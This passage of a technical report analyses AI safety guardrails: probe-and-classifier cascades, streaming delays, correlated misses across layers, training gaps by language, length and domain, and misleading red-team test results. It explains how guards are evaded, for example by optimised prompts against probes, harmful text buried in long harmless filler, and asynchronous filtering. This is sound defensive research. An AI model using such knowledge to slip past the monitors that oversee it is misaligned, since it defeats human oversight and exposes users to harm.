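With $m_1=2\%$ and $m_2=5\%$, the overall miss rate is 6.9%. Even a flawless second stage would leave the first stage's 2%, so an operator who improves the second-stage classifier and sees little change in the overall rate should check what the first stage misses. If the first stage keeps scoring a response as the model writes it, it has more chances to escalate, and a miss becomes final only if the score stays below the threshold to the end.

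In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind used a cheap probe with two thresholds to screen prompts for requests to help with cyberattacks. The system passes prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. One version had a lower weighted error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. But nothing checks the probe's false alarms above the upper threshold, so they are no longer harmless. These guards also read only the prompt, so they can't detect harm that becomes apparent in the response.

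### Adding a probe

In the first cascade, the stage that read everything accounted for most of the cost. The final system replaces that stage with a probe, which reuses activations the guarded model already computes. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Google's open Gemma models. A probe reading every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even the 4-billion-parameter model as a separate guard takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

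A probe needs access to a model's activations, so a company that uses another firm's model through a programming interface can't install one. The probe also has to match the model whose activations it reads, so the operator must check it again when that model changes.

For each exchange, the final system works as follows:

1. The probe scores the exchange continuously while the guarded model reads the prompt and writes the response.
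2. If the score stays below a threshold, the exchange continues and no other classifier reads it.
3. If the score passes the threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate exchange classifier, which reads the text.
4. The system combines both scores and stops the response if the result is too high.

The combined score is

$$z_{\text{final}}=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

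Each $z$ is a logit, which is a probability $p$ written as $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A logit of zero means 50%, and the logit grows without limit as the probability approaches 100%. Suppose the probe's probability of harm is 95% and the classifier's is 20%. Their logits are about 2.94 and −1.39, and the combined logit is about 1.0, or 73%. Whether the system blocks the exchange depends on the final threshold.

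Averaging lets the classifier correct the probe's false alarms, but it can also cancel a correct alarm. If the classifier wrongly assigns a 99.9% probability that an exchange is harmless, its logit is −6.9. The probe would then have to assign a probability of harm above 99.6% to bring the combined score up to zero. A system that blocked whenever either score was high would avoid this, but it would also block more harmless exchanges.

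| Design | What reads the exchange | Relative cost | Share escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | one classifier for the input, another for the output | 100 | none |
| Exchange classifier | one classifier for both together | 150 | none |
| Two-stage cascade | a small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | about 10% |
| Final system | a probe, then the probe and a classifier combined | 3.5 | about 5.5% |

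The last two compute figures in the table are consistent with each other. If the first stage of the earlier cascade used 77% of its compute, the second stage used about 6.4 of the 27.8 while reading 10% of traffic. A similar classifier reading 5.5% would use about 3.5, which is the final system's total, so the probe adds almost nothing. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the final system's overhead at roughly 1% of the compute used to run the guarded model, compared with 23.7% for the first generation.

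The final system escalated 5.5% of traffic in its trial and flagged 0.05%, so it sent about 110 exchanges to the second stage for each one it flagged. Escalating so many exchanges protects against misses by the probe. But a harmful exchange that the probe scores as clearly safe never reaches the classifier, even if the classifier would have flagged it.

A probe can also dilute the evidence it receives. The simplest probes average their scores over all tokens, so a harmful passage of 100 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt gets 1% of the weight. Kramár and colleagues instead tried using the highest-scoring token or the highest-scoring run of ten tokens. If a probe relies on single tokens, one stray high score could stop a harmless response. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores with a running average that gives recent tokens the most weight. More training can partly make up for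 a weaker design. Kramár and colleagues found that training on long prompts gave results similar to those of their new probes, but took more than ten times the resources.

### Acting in time

Even a guard that sees everything can act too late. If it waits for the complete response, it has all the evidence, but the user either has to wait too or has already read the text by the time the guard acts.

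Cloud providers let developers choose whether a response waits for the guardrail's scan. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode for Amazon's guardrails that holds back each piece of a response until it has been scanned, which delays the text. The alternative, asynchronous mode, sends the text without waiting for the scan. Developers have an obvious reason to prefer the faster mode. The documentation of AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, has a page called *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream* for people whose responses arrive slowly and in large chunks. The page includes a fix that users have reported, which is to switch Microsoft's output filter to asynchronous mode.

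In a hypothetical system, the model generates 80 tokens a second, and a guard scans the response every 50 tokens, taking half a second each time. If the system shows text immediately, a user can read a harmful batch of 50 tokens and another 40 before the guard stops the response. A more accurate classifier wouldn't change this, because the scan would still finish at the same time.

Ninety tokens may be too few to explain a complicated procedure but enough to reveal a password. With AI agents, which act through software tools, a short delay can be as bad as having no guard. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, points out that an agent can delete a production database in a single call. A guard on such an agent has to finish its check before the action runs.

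### Why a second layer helps less than expected

If one guard has a blind spot, the natural response is to add another guard. Safety engineers call this defence in depth, which *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) explains as having several protections, so that safety is maintained even if some fail. It is often pictured as a stack of Swiss cheese slices, where each slice covers holes in the one before. How much a second guard helps depends on whether it has the same blind spots as the first.

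Take two guards that each miss 5% of harmful exchanges, either of which can block an exchange without the other. If their misses are independent, both miss $0.05\times0.05=0.25\%$. Now suppose that 2 percentage points of each guard's misses have a common cause, such as a kind of harm that neither has learned to recognise. Both guards miss those 2% together. Among the other 98% of harmful exchanges, each guard misses 3 in 98, or about 3.06%, and these misses are independent. The share that gets past both is

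$$0.02+0.98\times\left(\frac{3}{98}\right)^2\approx0.0209$$

or about 2.1%, more than eight times the first figure, although neither guard's own miss rate has changed. A third guard with the same weaknesses would reduce it only to 2.003%, whereas three fully independent guards would miss 0.0125%.

The calculation is a case of a general bound in Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a proposed control architecture for high-risk generative AI, published in July 2026. Let $\gamma$ be the probability of a common cause that could make every layer fail at once, and let $\varepsilon_j$ be layer $j$'s miss rate when that cause is absent. If the layers are otherwise independent, the probability that all of them miss is at most

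$$\gamma+(1-\gamma)\prod_j\varepsilon_j$$

Adding layers shrinks the product but doesn't change $\gamma$. If $\gamma$ is 2%, an operator can't use this bound to guarantee a joint miss rate below 1%, however good the individual layers become. In SAGE, the operator has to measure $\gamma$. Eslamimehr's experiment compares the answers of ten commercial models, so it doesn't show how large $\gamma$ is for a real set of guards.

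Correlation gives another way to express the overlap. If two guards miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses on the same inputs, then

$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

In the example, $\rho$ is about 0.39, which is enough to account for most of the joint misses because the miss rates are so low.

All this assumes that either guard can block alone. In a cascade that blocks only when both stages agree, overlap between their misses lowers the overall miss rate instead of raising it. Two stages that each miss 5% independently would let through 9.75%. With the 2-point common cause, they would let through about 7.9%, because more of their misses fall on the same exchanges.

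### How much real guards overlap

Software engineers met this problem long before language models, when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written programs for the same task would fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recounts that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on the hard parts. Programs written by AI models show the same pattern. The paper cites work by Nogueira and colleagues with twelve models and 224 problems, in which a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

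Yang measured how often guards on agents' actions miss the same cases. Of 560 actions that a guard should have blocked, two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5%. They both missed the same 5.2%, compared with about 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A layer of 174 fixed text patterns missed 13.4% alone. Paired with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. These figures count an action as caught if a guard refers it to a human.

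Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

$$n=\frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g}$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The two judges came to 1.32 layers, and the patterns with a judge came to 2.06. The invented guards with a 2-point common cause come to 1.29, so that example is close to what Yang found for two real judges.

However, fixed patterns are not necessarily a good second layer. They missed 52.9% on a collection of actions outside the subjects they were written for. A guard that decided by coin toss would also miss about half, even though its errors would be independent of the judges' errors. When Yang added patterns for cloud services, the layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth by one way of counting, but the new patterns caught nothing that had got past any group of three judges. Yang's data are also too limited to prove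 that the patterns and the judges are independent, and nobody was trying to evade them. An attacker who knew the patterns could write an action that matched none of them.

### Where the shared misses come from

According to Eslamimehr, layers fail together when they share training data, base models, policy categories or infrastructure. The resulting recommendation is to vary all of these, as well as the vendor. Yang's results support varying the kind of guard, but give little support for varying the vendor. A judge from another company, tested with full records of which model had answered, overlapped with the others almost as much as judges from the same company did.

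One explanation is that some cases are hard for every system. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, attacked seven safeguards separately, using the same 100 harmful requests, and recorded which requests succeeded against each. The successes overlapped heavily. But two runs of the same attack on a model with no safeguards also overlapped, with a correlation of 0.62, and no pair of safeguards was clearly above that level. When the one dedicated guard model was excluded, controlling for how easily the unprotected model answered each request removed 71% of the association between safeguards. The attacker adapted the prompts to each safeguard, so the requests were the same but the inputs were not, and these correlations can't be used directly in the formula above, which assumes identical inputs. Yang used identical inputs and estimated that difficulty explained 32%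 to 62% of the judges' excess overlap, depending on the method.

If difficulty is a large part of the cause, replacing one text classifier with another won't remove much of $\gamma$. A guard that receives different information is more likely to reduce it, because a case that is hard to judge from the text may be easier to judge from something else. Anthropic's combination of a probe and a classifier is an example. When Cunningham and colleagues compared how their guards ranked a collection of attempted attacks, the probe and the classifier agreed less than two text classifiers did, although all of them had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers, and used less compute.

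A short calculation shows why low correlation helps an averaged score. If two scores have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $r$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{1+r}{2}$$

At $r=0.9$, averaging removes only 5% of the variance. At $r=0.4$, it removes 30%.

The measured correlation is between scores, whereas $\gamma$ concerns joint misses, so the correlation doesn't give a value for $\gamma$. A lower correlation doesn't mean that $\gamma$ is near zero, because the probe and the classifier both learn from examples based on the same constitution, and a harm that the constitution omits is a common cause of misses for both.

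Anthropic also argues that a model's internal activations are much harder to manipulate than its output. Alotaibi and Ahmed's results show that this depends on the probe and the attacker. One of their probes, which read a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, an older open model, blocked 89% of plain harmful requests but none after an attacker had optimised the prompts against it. On another model, Llama 2, the same type of probe still blocked 49% after such an attack. Their attacker could check every candidate prompt against the probe, which Anthropic's users can't do, and Anthropic's probe reads all layers and follows the whole response. The result is still a reason not to assume that a probe will work when the text classifier fails.

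Operators can't calculate how well a stack of guardrail layers will work by multiplying the results for each layer. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked their assembled stack, more attacks got through than the layers' separate results implied, in every comparison precise enough to tell. False blocks also add up when any layer can block a prompt on its own. The separate results implied that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless test prompts, but it refused 83%.

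## Training gaps: what the guard never learned

A training gap is a mismatch, already present at release, between a guard's training examples and its traffic. The guard receives all the information it needs to judge an exchange, but it has seen too few similar examples to judge it correctly. Suppose a bank trains a guard on questions in English, then launches its assistant in Wales. Some customers write in Welsh on the first morning, and the guard misjudges their messages because its training included no Welsh examples.

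Drift, by contrast, develops after release. If the bank had launched in English only and added Welsh a year later, the same errors would count as drift. An alarm triggered by falling accuracy won't detect the bank's actual training gap, because accuracy on Welsh was poor from the start and never fell. But the bank could have found the gap before launch by comparing its training data with the customers it expected.

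### A self-harm detector trained on social media

Zhang and Ren (2025), in *Challenges and Remedies of Domain-Specific Classifiers as LLM Guardrails*, describe a detector built at IBM to recognise text that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. They used 40,000 Reddit posts to train and test it, labelling posts from the SuicideWatch forum as self-harm and posts from a forum for teenagers as harmless. The detector did well on the 10% of posts they kept for testing.

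They then ran it on 20,000 records from their internal language-model logs, which contained both users' prompts and models' responses. Five people had labelled the logs independently, and the researchers kept only records on which all five agreed. They reported that moving from human posts to machine text on every kind of subject led to so many false refusals that such guards were almost unusable.

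The percentages in the paper are precise enough to work out the counts behind them:

| | Reddit test posts | Model logs | Model logs, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 3.97% | 64.04% (57 of 89) | 6.74% (6 of 89) |
| False-block rate | 1.77% | 0.37% (74 of 19,911) | 0.09% (18 of 19,911) |
| Share of flags that were correct | 98.13% | 30.19% (32 of 106) | 82.18% (83 of 101) |

About 70% of the detector's flags on the logs were wrong, which fits the complaint about false refusals. But its false-block rate was lower on the logs than on Reddit. Self-harm was much rarer in the logs, appearing in only 89 of the 20,000 records compared with about half the Reddit posts, and that alone is enough to explain the false refusals. With its Reddit error rates, the detector would have caught about 85 of the 89 cases and wrongly flagged about 352 harmless records, so only 20% of its flags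 would have been correct. The training gap shows in the miss rate, which rose from 4% on Reddit to 64% on the logs.

Zhang and Ren proposed two causes. One was that language models write differently from people. To test this, they had another model paraphrase the Reddit test posts and ran the original detector on the results. Misses rose from 3.97% to 30.15%, while false blocks rose only from 1.77% to 1.87%. The researchers assume the paraphrases kept the original meaning because more than 98% of them scored above 0.8 for similarity to the originals. However, one published paraphrase omits the writer's statement that they feel alone, so lost content may explain some of the extra misses. The paraphrases also still have the content of Reddit posts, which differs from that of an assistant's answers.

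The other proposed cause was that people use language models for far more subjects than the two forums cover. Zhang and Ren ran the detector on the logs, had people check everything it flagged, and collected the false alarms. After removing duplicates and checking for variety, they added these records to the training data as a third class, "neutral", and retrained the detector on 40,000 balanced examples. The last column of the table shows the results. A version with only two classes, self-harm and the false alarms from the logs, caught two more cases but raised ten more false alarms.

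The drop in false alarms is expected, since the guard was retrained on false alarms. It may be overstated if the retraining logs overlapped with the 20,000 used for testing, and the paper doesn't say whether they did. The drop in misses is harder to explain because the added examples were all harmless, and the paper gives no reason for it. Testing on fresh logs would help with both questions.

Zhang and Ren call the problem "data drift between training and production environments". Under this report's definition it is a training gap, because the detector could fail without anything changing after release. Language models were already writing about programming, recipes and many other subjects when the researchers chose two Reddit forums as their training data.

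### Generating examples from a written policy

Collecting real examples is slow, and people rarely write down the worst harms in a convenient form, so many developers have a language model write training examples. *When in Doubt, Cascade* (2024) compared detectors of social bias and found that those trained only on human-curated data had extremely high false-block rates. Detectors trained only on synthetic data did better but were not the best, which suggests that the human data contained something the synthetic data lacked.

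For its Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic starts from the written policy:

1. The constitution lists classes of content that are allowed and classes that are not. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, and recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. With the help of Claude, the developers generate many prompts and responses for every class.
3. They translate these examples into other languages and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer what it should refuse.
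4. They train the classifiers on the result, together with a fixed set of harmless queries that a contractor wrote.

The method is quick to update, because developers can generate thousands of new examples from a new rule. But anything the policy omits will also be missing from the data. Suppose a constitution has 30 classes, and the developers generate 1,000 prompts for each and translate every prompt into nine more languages. They have 300,000 examples, but none for a class the constitution leaves out. Translation and restyling change how a request is written but don't add new subjects.

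A complete policy doesn't guarantee complete training data, because turning the policy into examples can leave things out. In *ExpGuard*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a guard for finance, medicine and law. They collected technical terms from Wikipedia, had GPT-4o remove those it considered irrelevant to harm, and had three people vote on the rest, which left 2,646 terms. GPT-4o then wrote harmful prompts around each term. Separate prompts based on Wikipedia articles served as the harmless examples. A dangerous practice would get no examples of its own if its name never entered the list or if GPT-4o wrongly removed it.

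The model used to generate training examples also affects what a guard learns. GPT-4o tended to refuse to write harmful prompts, so Choi and colleagues had to work around this. A less persistent team could end up with the fewest examples of the most serious harms. For the harmful responses, the researchers used Mistral-7B, an older model that complies more readily. A guard trained on those responses may have had no examples of harmful advice as fluent or detailed as a current model could write.

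Quality filters can also create gaps. Three language models labelled each example, and Choi and colleagues kept it only if at least two assigned the same category. They therefore discarded a prompt that all three models labelled unsafe if each assigned a different category. The filter removed 4.8% of the specialised examples. Some were probably nonsense, but others may have been harms that fall between categories, which will also appear in the guard's traffic.

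### Learning to judge an unfinished response

The guards described so far learn from labels on complete texts. A guard that judges a response while the model is writing it has a further difficulty, because it has to decide partway through but its training label applies to the whole exchange.

Two training exchanges might begin with the same harmless explanation of how bacteria grow. One ends there and is labelled "harmless". The other goes on to give dangerous instructions, and all of it is labelled "harmful", including the opening. If both kinds of exchange are equally common, ordinary training pushes the guard towards predicting a 50% probability of harm throughout the harmless opening they share.

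Cunningham and colleagues dealt with this when they trained the probe that screens all traffic in Anthropic's cascade. For each token $t$, the probe computes a logit $z_t$ from the model's activations. During training, the developers average it over the last $M$ tokens, with $M=16$:

$$\bar z_t=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{k=0}^{M-1}z_{t-k}$$

Averaging the logits keeps one stray token from getting a whole exchange flagged as harmful. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of +10, the average is about −3.1, which corresponds to a 4% probability of harm. When the probe is in use, the developers use a different average that needs only one stored number.

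They then compute the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Let $y$ be the label of the exchange, 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless, and let $p_t$ be the probability that corresponds to $\bar z_t$. The loss at one token is $\ell_t=-\ln p_t$ if $y=1$ and $\ell_t=-\ln(1-p_t)$ if $y=0$. An ordinary loss would average these over all tokens. The probe's loss gives each token a weight that depends on its score:

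$$\mathcal L=\sum_t w_t\,\ell_t,\qquad w_t=\frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{s}e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

The sums start at the first token that has a full window of 16 behind it. The temperature $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. When it is near zero, only the highest-scoring token counts, and at very high values all tokens count equally. Cunningham and colleagues used $\tau=1$.

Suppose an exchange has four scored tokens. Three are harmless and have a smoothed logit of −4, and the last is harmful and has +3. Since $e^{-4}\approx0.018$ and $e^{3}\approx20.09$, the last token's weight is

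$$w_4=\frac{20.09}{20.09+3\times0.018}\approx0.997$$

The other three share the remaining 0.3%. The effect on the loss depends on the label:

| Label of the exchange | Ordinary average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 3.03 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 0.78 | 3.04 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe was right to score the opening as safe and raise the alarm at the end. The ordinary loss would still penalise it heavily for the opening, but the weighted loss would be close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the +3 is a false alarm. The ordinary loss averages that mistake with three correct scores, while the weighted loss comes almost entirely from the mistake. This matches how the probe is used, since one confident false alarm can stop the rest of a response.

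Even with the weighting, the loss is high if the probe scores every token of a harmful exchange as safe. If all four tokens had a logit of −4, their weights would be equal and the loss would be about 4.02. Cunningham and colleagues compared versions with and without each change, and found that smoothing and weighting each reduced the success rate of attacks, and using both reduced it most.

A better loss function helps a classifier learn more from its training examples, but it can't add missing ones. The researchers trained the probe on about a quarter of their exchanges and found that using more did not improve its performance. They suggest that data more representative of real traffic could produce better classifiers.

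### Gaps by language

Published measurements show how large training gaps can be in available guards. Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, tested eight guards in English and ten African languages, including Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu. For the test, 155 specialists in six African countries, including health workers, teachers and lawyers, wrote hostile queries. GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for each query, and other models wrote one conversation that obeyed the rules and one that broke them. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into the African languages, and discarded translations that scored below 70% on an automatic quality check.

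An F1 score is high only if a guard catches most violations and raises few false alarms. The eight guards averaged 71 in English and 52 when both the rules and the conversations were in an African language. Seven of the eight scored lower than they did in English. None had trained on rules and conversations in these African languages, so the pattern fits a training gap.

A guard that can read conversations in a language may not follow rules written in it. The larger version of gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI guard that reads its rules at run time, scored 95 in English. It scored 81 when only the conversation was in an African language and 52 when the rules were too. DynaGuard, by contrast, did better with translated rules, so an operator has to test a guard with both English and translated rules.

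The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The quality filter removed many translated items, leaving only 39 in Nyanja, so the African and English tests do not contain the same cases. Native speakers checked 20 items in each of four languages to set the filter's threshold, which the researchers then applied to all ten, so some of the lost accuracy may come from poor translation.

### Gaps by length

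Most guards learn from short texts, but users now attach whole reports, and models write long chains of reasoning. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded short labelled samples with harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guard configurations at total lengths from 256 to 32,768 words. On average, the guards caught 76% of the unsafe samples at the shortest length and 25% at the longest. Their accuracy on safe samples hardly changed.

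Guards might miss harmful content in long inputs because of the length itself or because harmless text obscures the harmful part. To separate the two explanations, Chen and colleagues filled the same lengths with copies of the unsafe sample. Detection fell from 85% to 68%, compared with a 51-point fall when the filler was harmless, so the harmless text appears to be the larger cause. Detection also fell when the filler was real chat, computer code or Chinese text, though the samples were still artificial combinations.

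Several guards appear in both studies, and three of them show how much their weaknesses can differ:

| | F1 in English | F1 in African languages | Unsafe samples caught at 256 words | At 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20B) | 97 | 78 | 84% | 69% |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 50 | 38 | 66% | 15% |
| PolyGuard (7B) | 58 | 61 | 92% | 50% |

PolyGuard, trained on many languages, performed no worse in the African languages but missed half the unsafe samples in long texts. Results on short texts gave no indication of how another guard, WildGuard, would do on long ones. It caught 86% of unsafe samples at the shortest length and almost none at the longest, partly because many of its outputs were no longer readable as verdicts.

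Splitting a long text into pieces can reduce the long-text failure without retraining. Chen and colleagues had the guard check each piece and flagged the whole text if the guard judged any piece unsafe. They chose the piece size for each guard and text length, which raised the average F1 of six guards from 65 to 82 on their main test. Splitting takes more computation and gives the guard more chances to raise a false alarm. If a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless pieces and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 6% of harmless texts that have 64 pieces. Splitting can also separate a harmful response from the question that explains it.

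A similar failure can come from a design fault. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) examines a guard whose default text encoder discards everything after 256 tokens. In a test that put a source passage before the question and answer, the encoder cut off the question and answer in every input longer than 1,000 tokens. An investigator should rule out such a limit before collecting more data.

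### Gaps by type of content

Ordinary words can have technical meanings that a general guard has not learned. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's value to allow for risk, and concealing it can mislead investors. A guard that has learned only the everyday meaning of the word is unlikely to flag the request.

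Choi and colleagues tested their guard on 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law that specialists had labelled. It beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. This supports their view that general guards lack specialised knowledge, but the comparison favours the new guard because the researchers split one dataset to train and test it. Part of its advantage may come from familiarity with how they generate prompts.

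Many guards were also not built to judge actions on a computer. *OSGuard* (2026) tested guards on the actions of agents that operate a desktop. For one guard, DeAction, 82% of the actions it flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 21% of all unsafe actions. The same underlying model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, caught 48% when the experimenters simply instructed it to act as a guard. Some of DeAction's misses must therefore come from how its developers set it up, rather than from gaps in the model's knowledge.

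The wording of training examples can matter as much as their subject. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that guards treat blunt wording as a sign of harm. Training one guard on varied wordings raised its detection rate from 24% to 89% on harmful requests that the guarded model would answer.

### Looking for gaps before release

The easiest check is to count the training examples in each category, language and length range. Zhang and Ren did this for the original Llama Guard and found 89 prompts about self-harm among roughly 10,200. A low count shows developers where to test first, though it doesn't prove that the guard will fail.

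The next step is to compare the training data with real traffic sampled from a pilot, a shadow deployment or an existing product. The sample has to be large enough to include uncommon uses. If a use makes up 0.1% of traffic, a random sample of 3,000 exchanges has a 95% chance of containing at least one example. Harmful exchanges may be too rare to appear in useful numbers, so this comparison mostly reveals gaps in the training data's coverage of harmless exchanges.

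Software can find the training example most similar to each sampled exchange by converting each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. *ToolSafe* (2026) used this method to compare the training data of a guard for agents with its tests. For one test set, the closest match scored only 0.725, where 1 means identical. A low score is reassuring in a test because it suggests the guard hadn't already seen the answers, but in a sample of traffic it would be a warning that the guard hadn't been trained on anything similar.

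High similarity between training examples and traffic is only weak evidence that the training data are adequate. Nearly all of Zhang and Ren's paraphrases scored above 0.8 for similarity to the original posts, yet the detector missed over seven times as many paraphrases as originals. A team can also train a simple classifier to distinguish training examples from traffic. If the classifier does this easily, people should read the examples it separates most clearly, because the difference may be harmless formatting or a subject missing from the training data.

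**Auditing the labels.** Training data can cover a subject but label it in a way that teaches a guard the wrong rule. Choi and colleagues give a question about arbitrage betting, which exploits differences between bookmakers' odds, as an example of a harmful prompt, though they acknowledge in their explanation that the practice isn't always illegal. A bank or a betting company might accept such a question, but a guard trained on that label would learn to block it.

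Wrong labels also distort measurement. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports an audit of an English benchmark that had labelled harmless content as harmful, which inflated the guard's miss rate. If 10% of the exchanges labelled harmful are actually harmless, a guard that makes no mistakes will appear to miss 10%. Auditors should read the cases where the guard and the label disagree, and also a random sample where they agree, since a guard trained on bad labels will often reproduce them. They should audit each language separately, because checking the English labels can't reveal mistakes that arose in translation.

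Keeping only examples on which every labeller agrees produces cleaner labels, but it removes the hard cases. Zhang and Ren required five matching labels, so their logs were probably easier to judge than the traffic they came from. A team that uses such a rule should keep the disputed examples in a separate set and test the guard on them.

**Holding out whole categories.** Developers usually test a guard on examples chosen at random from the same collection as the training data. If a generator wrote 50 versions of one request, some will probably end up in the training data and others in the test set, so the guard will be tested on near-copies of its training examples. Cunningham and colleagues avoided one form of this overlap by testing their probe only on attacks from people whose attempts were not in the training data.

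A team can apply the same idea to categories of harm. It could remove every example of fraud from the training data, retrain the guard, and measure how much fraud the guard still catches. Suppose it catches 60%, compared with 95% when fraud is in the training data. The lower figure better indicates how the guard would treat a harm that its developers forgot. Repeating the test with other categories shows which ones depend most on having their own examples, and the same procedure works for languages and lengths. The team then trains the released guard on all the data.

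Even 60% may be optimistic for a harm that nobody considered, which is likely to look less familiar to the guard than fraud did. The developers had thought of fraud, and the fraud examples may share vocabulary and style with the other categories because they all came from the same policy and probably the same generator.

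## Testing errors: when a good score misleads

A testing error is a fault in the evidence about a guard. It doesn't change how the guard behaves, but it misleads the owner about how well the guard works. Suppose a team tests a guard on 500 harmful requests from a public collection, sees it block 490, and reports a miss rate of 2%. The team doesn't know that the developers trained the guard on the same collection, or that it misses 30% of harmful requests that weren't in its training data. Correcting the figure might stop the team from releasing the guard.

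An investigator can look for such a fault by asking how likely the same score would have been if the guard were worse. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, does this calculation for tests of language models, and the same arithmetic applies to guards. Suppose one guard fails on 1 harmful prompt in 1,000 and a better one on 1 in 2,000. In a test of 520 prompts, the size of a popular public collection, the worse guard would have no failures 59% of the time and the better one 77% of the time. A clean result is therefore only 1.3 times as likely with the better guard as with the worse one.

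A clean test result is stronger evidence against common failures than against rare ones. A guard that fails on 1% of prompts has only a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts without a failure. Reaching the same confidence about a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 prompts. These figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent. Kaur adds that the test prompts must resemble those the system will receive in use, and that success must extend beyond the particular prompts tested.

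### What a pass supports

A fixed test set is a list of inputs that doesn't change in response to the guard. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes one made of successful attacks that outside testers had sent to an early version of its classifiers. An older system blocked 93.1% of them, and the version Anthropic was preparing to release blocked 98.3%, missing about a quarter as many. This is good evidence that the newer guard handles those attacks better, but the attackers wrote them against a different guard and had no chance to adapt them to the newer one.

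The size of a fixed set can also mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, the guard blocked 99.7% of 10,000 examples, all made by applying known jailbreak techniques to 25 biology questions. That is an average of 400 versions of each question, so the test covers few subjects despite its size.

A guard can also score low without being weak. The same guard blocked only 64.6% of the questions in WMDP, a public test of hazardous knowledge. Anthropic did not expect 100%, because the creators of WMDP had left out the questions most directly related to the threat. Fixed sets are still easy to run and repeatable, so they suit regression tests, where engineers check that a change hasn't broken something that used to work.

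In an automated adaptive test, a program tries an input, observes the result, revises the input and tries again. If the program never gets past the guard, the tester knows only that this program didn't find a way through with this budget and this access, and a better one might. Radar Digital's *Anthropic outperforms humans in 23 of 24 safety tests* relays a company claim from October 2026 that an automated system found weaknesses in safety classifiers within 48 hours and beat human participants in all but one test. If that holds up, passing a test against an older program will soon be much weaker evidence that a guard is secure.

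Human red-teamers can invent a new line of attack when one fails. If they still can't break a guard, that shows only that people with their skills couldn't do it in the time and for the reward they were given. Anthropic's report also describes a public challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Of the 339 people who got past the guard on the first question, only four got answers to all eight, and each of them needed an estimated 33 hours or more. If a company had hired the same four people for three working days, or about 24 hours, it would probably have reported that nobody could get all eight answers.

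Kaur's calculation also applies to failed campaigns, which are informative only if they would probably have succeeded against a weaker guard. If a team beats weak guards 90% of the time and strong ones 10% of the time, a failure is nine times as likely against a strong guard as against a weak one. If the team beats strong guards 85% of the time, a failure is only 1.5 times as likely. A failure by a team that rarely beats either kind of guard is also weak evidence, because the team would probably have failed against both.

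A successful attack shows that the guard can fail, but not how often. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) makes this point about language models, and *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) makes it about ordinary software.

Any of these tests can also make a guard look better than it is, because the model behind it may refuse attacks that the guard missed. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) separates two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that get past the whole system and produce a harmful answer, while the pass guardrail rate is the share that get past the guard, whether or not the model then refuses them. Suppose a guard lets through 400 of 1,000 attacks and the model refuses 380 of those. The attack success rate is 2%, but the pass guardrail rate is 40%. An operator who chose the guard for its 2% attack success rate and then installed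 it in front of a more compliant model could see more attacks succeed than expected.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) measured how much higher a guard scores when its test examples come from the same collections as its training data. The study combined 18 collections, totaling 105,000 malicious and harmless prompts, and trained probes on the activations of open models. Its main measure was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen malicious prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe reached an AUC of 0.997 on test prompts from collections it had trained on.

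Fomin then held out each collection in turn and tested a probe trained on the others. The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the share of pairs that the probe put in the wrong order rose from 3 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000.

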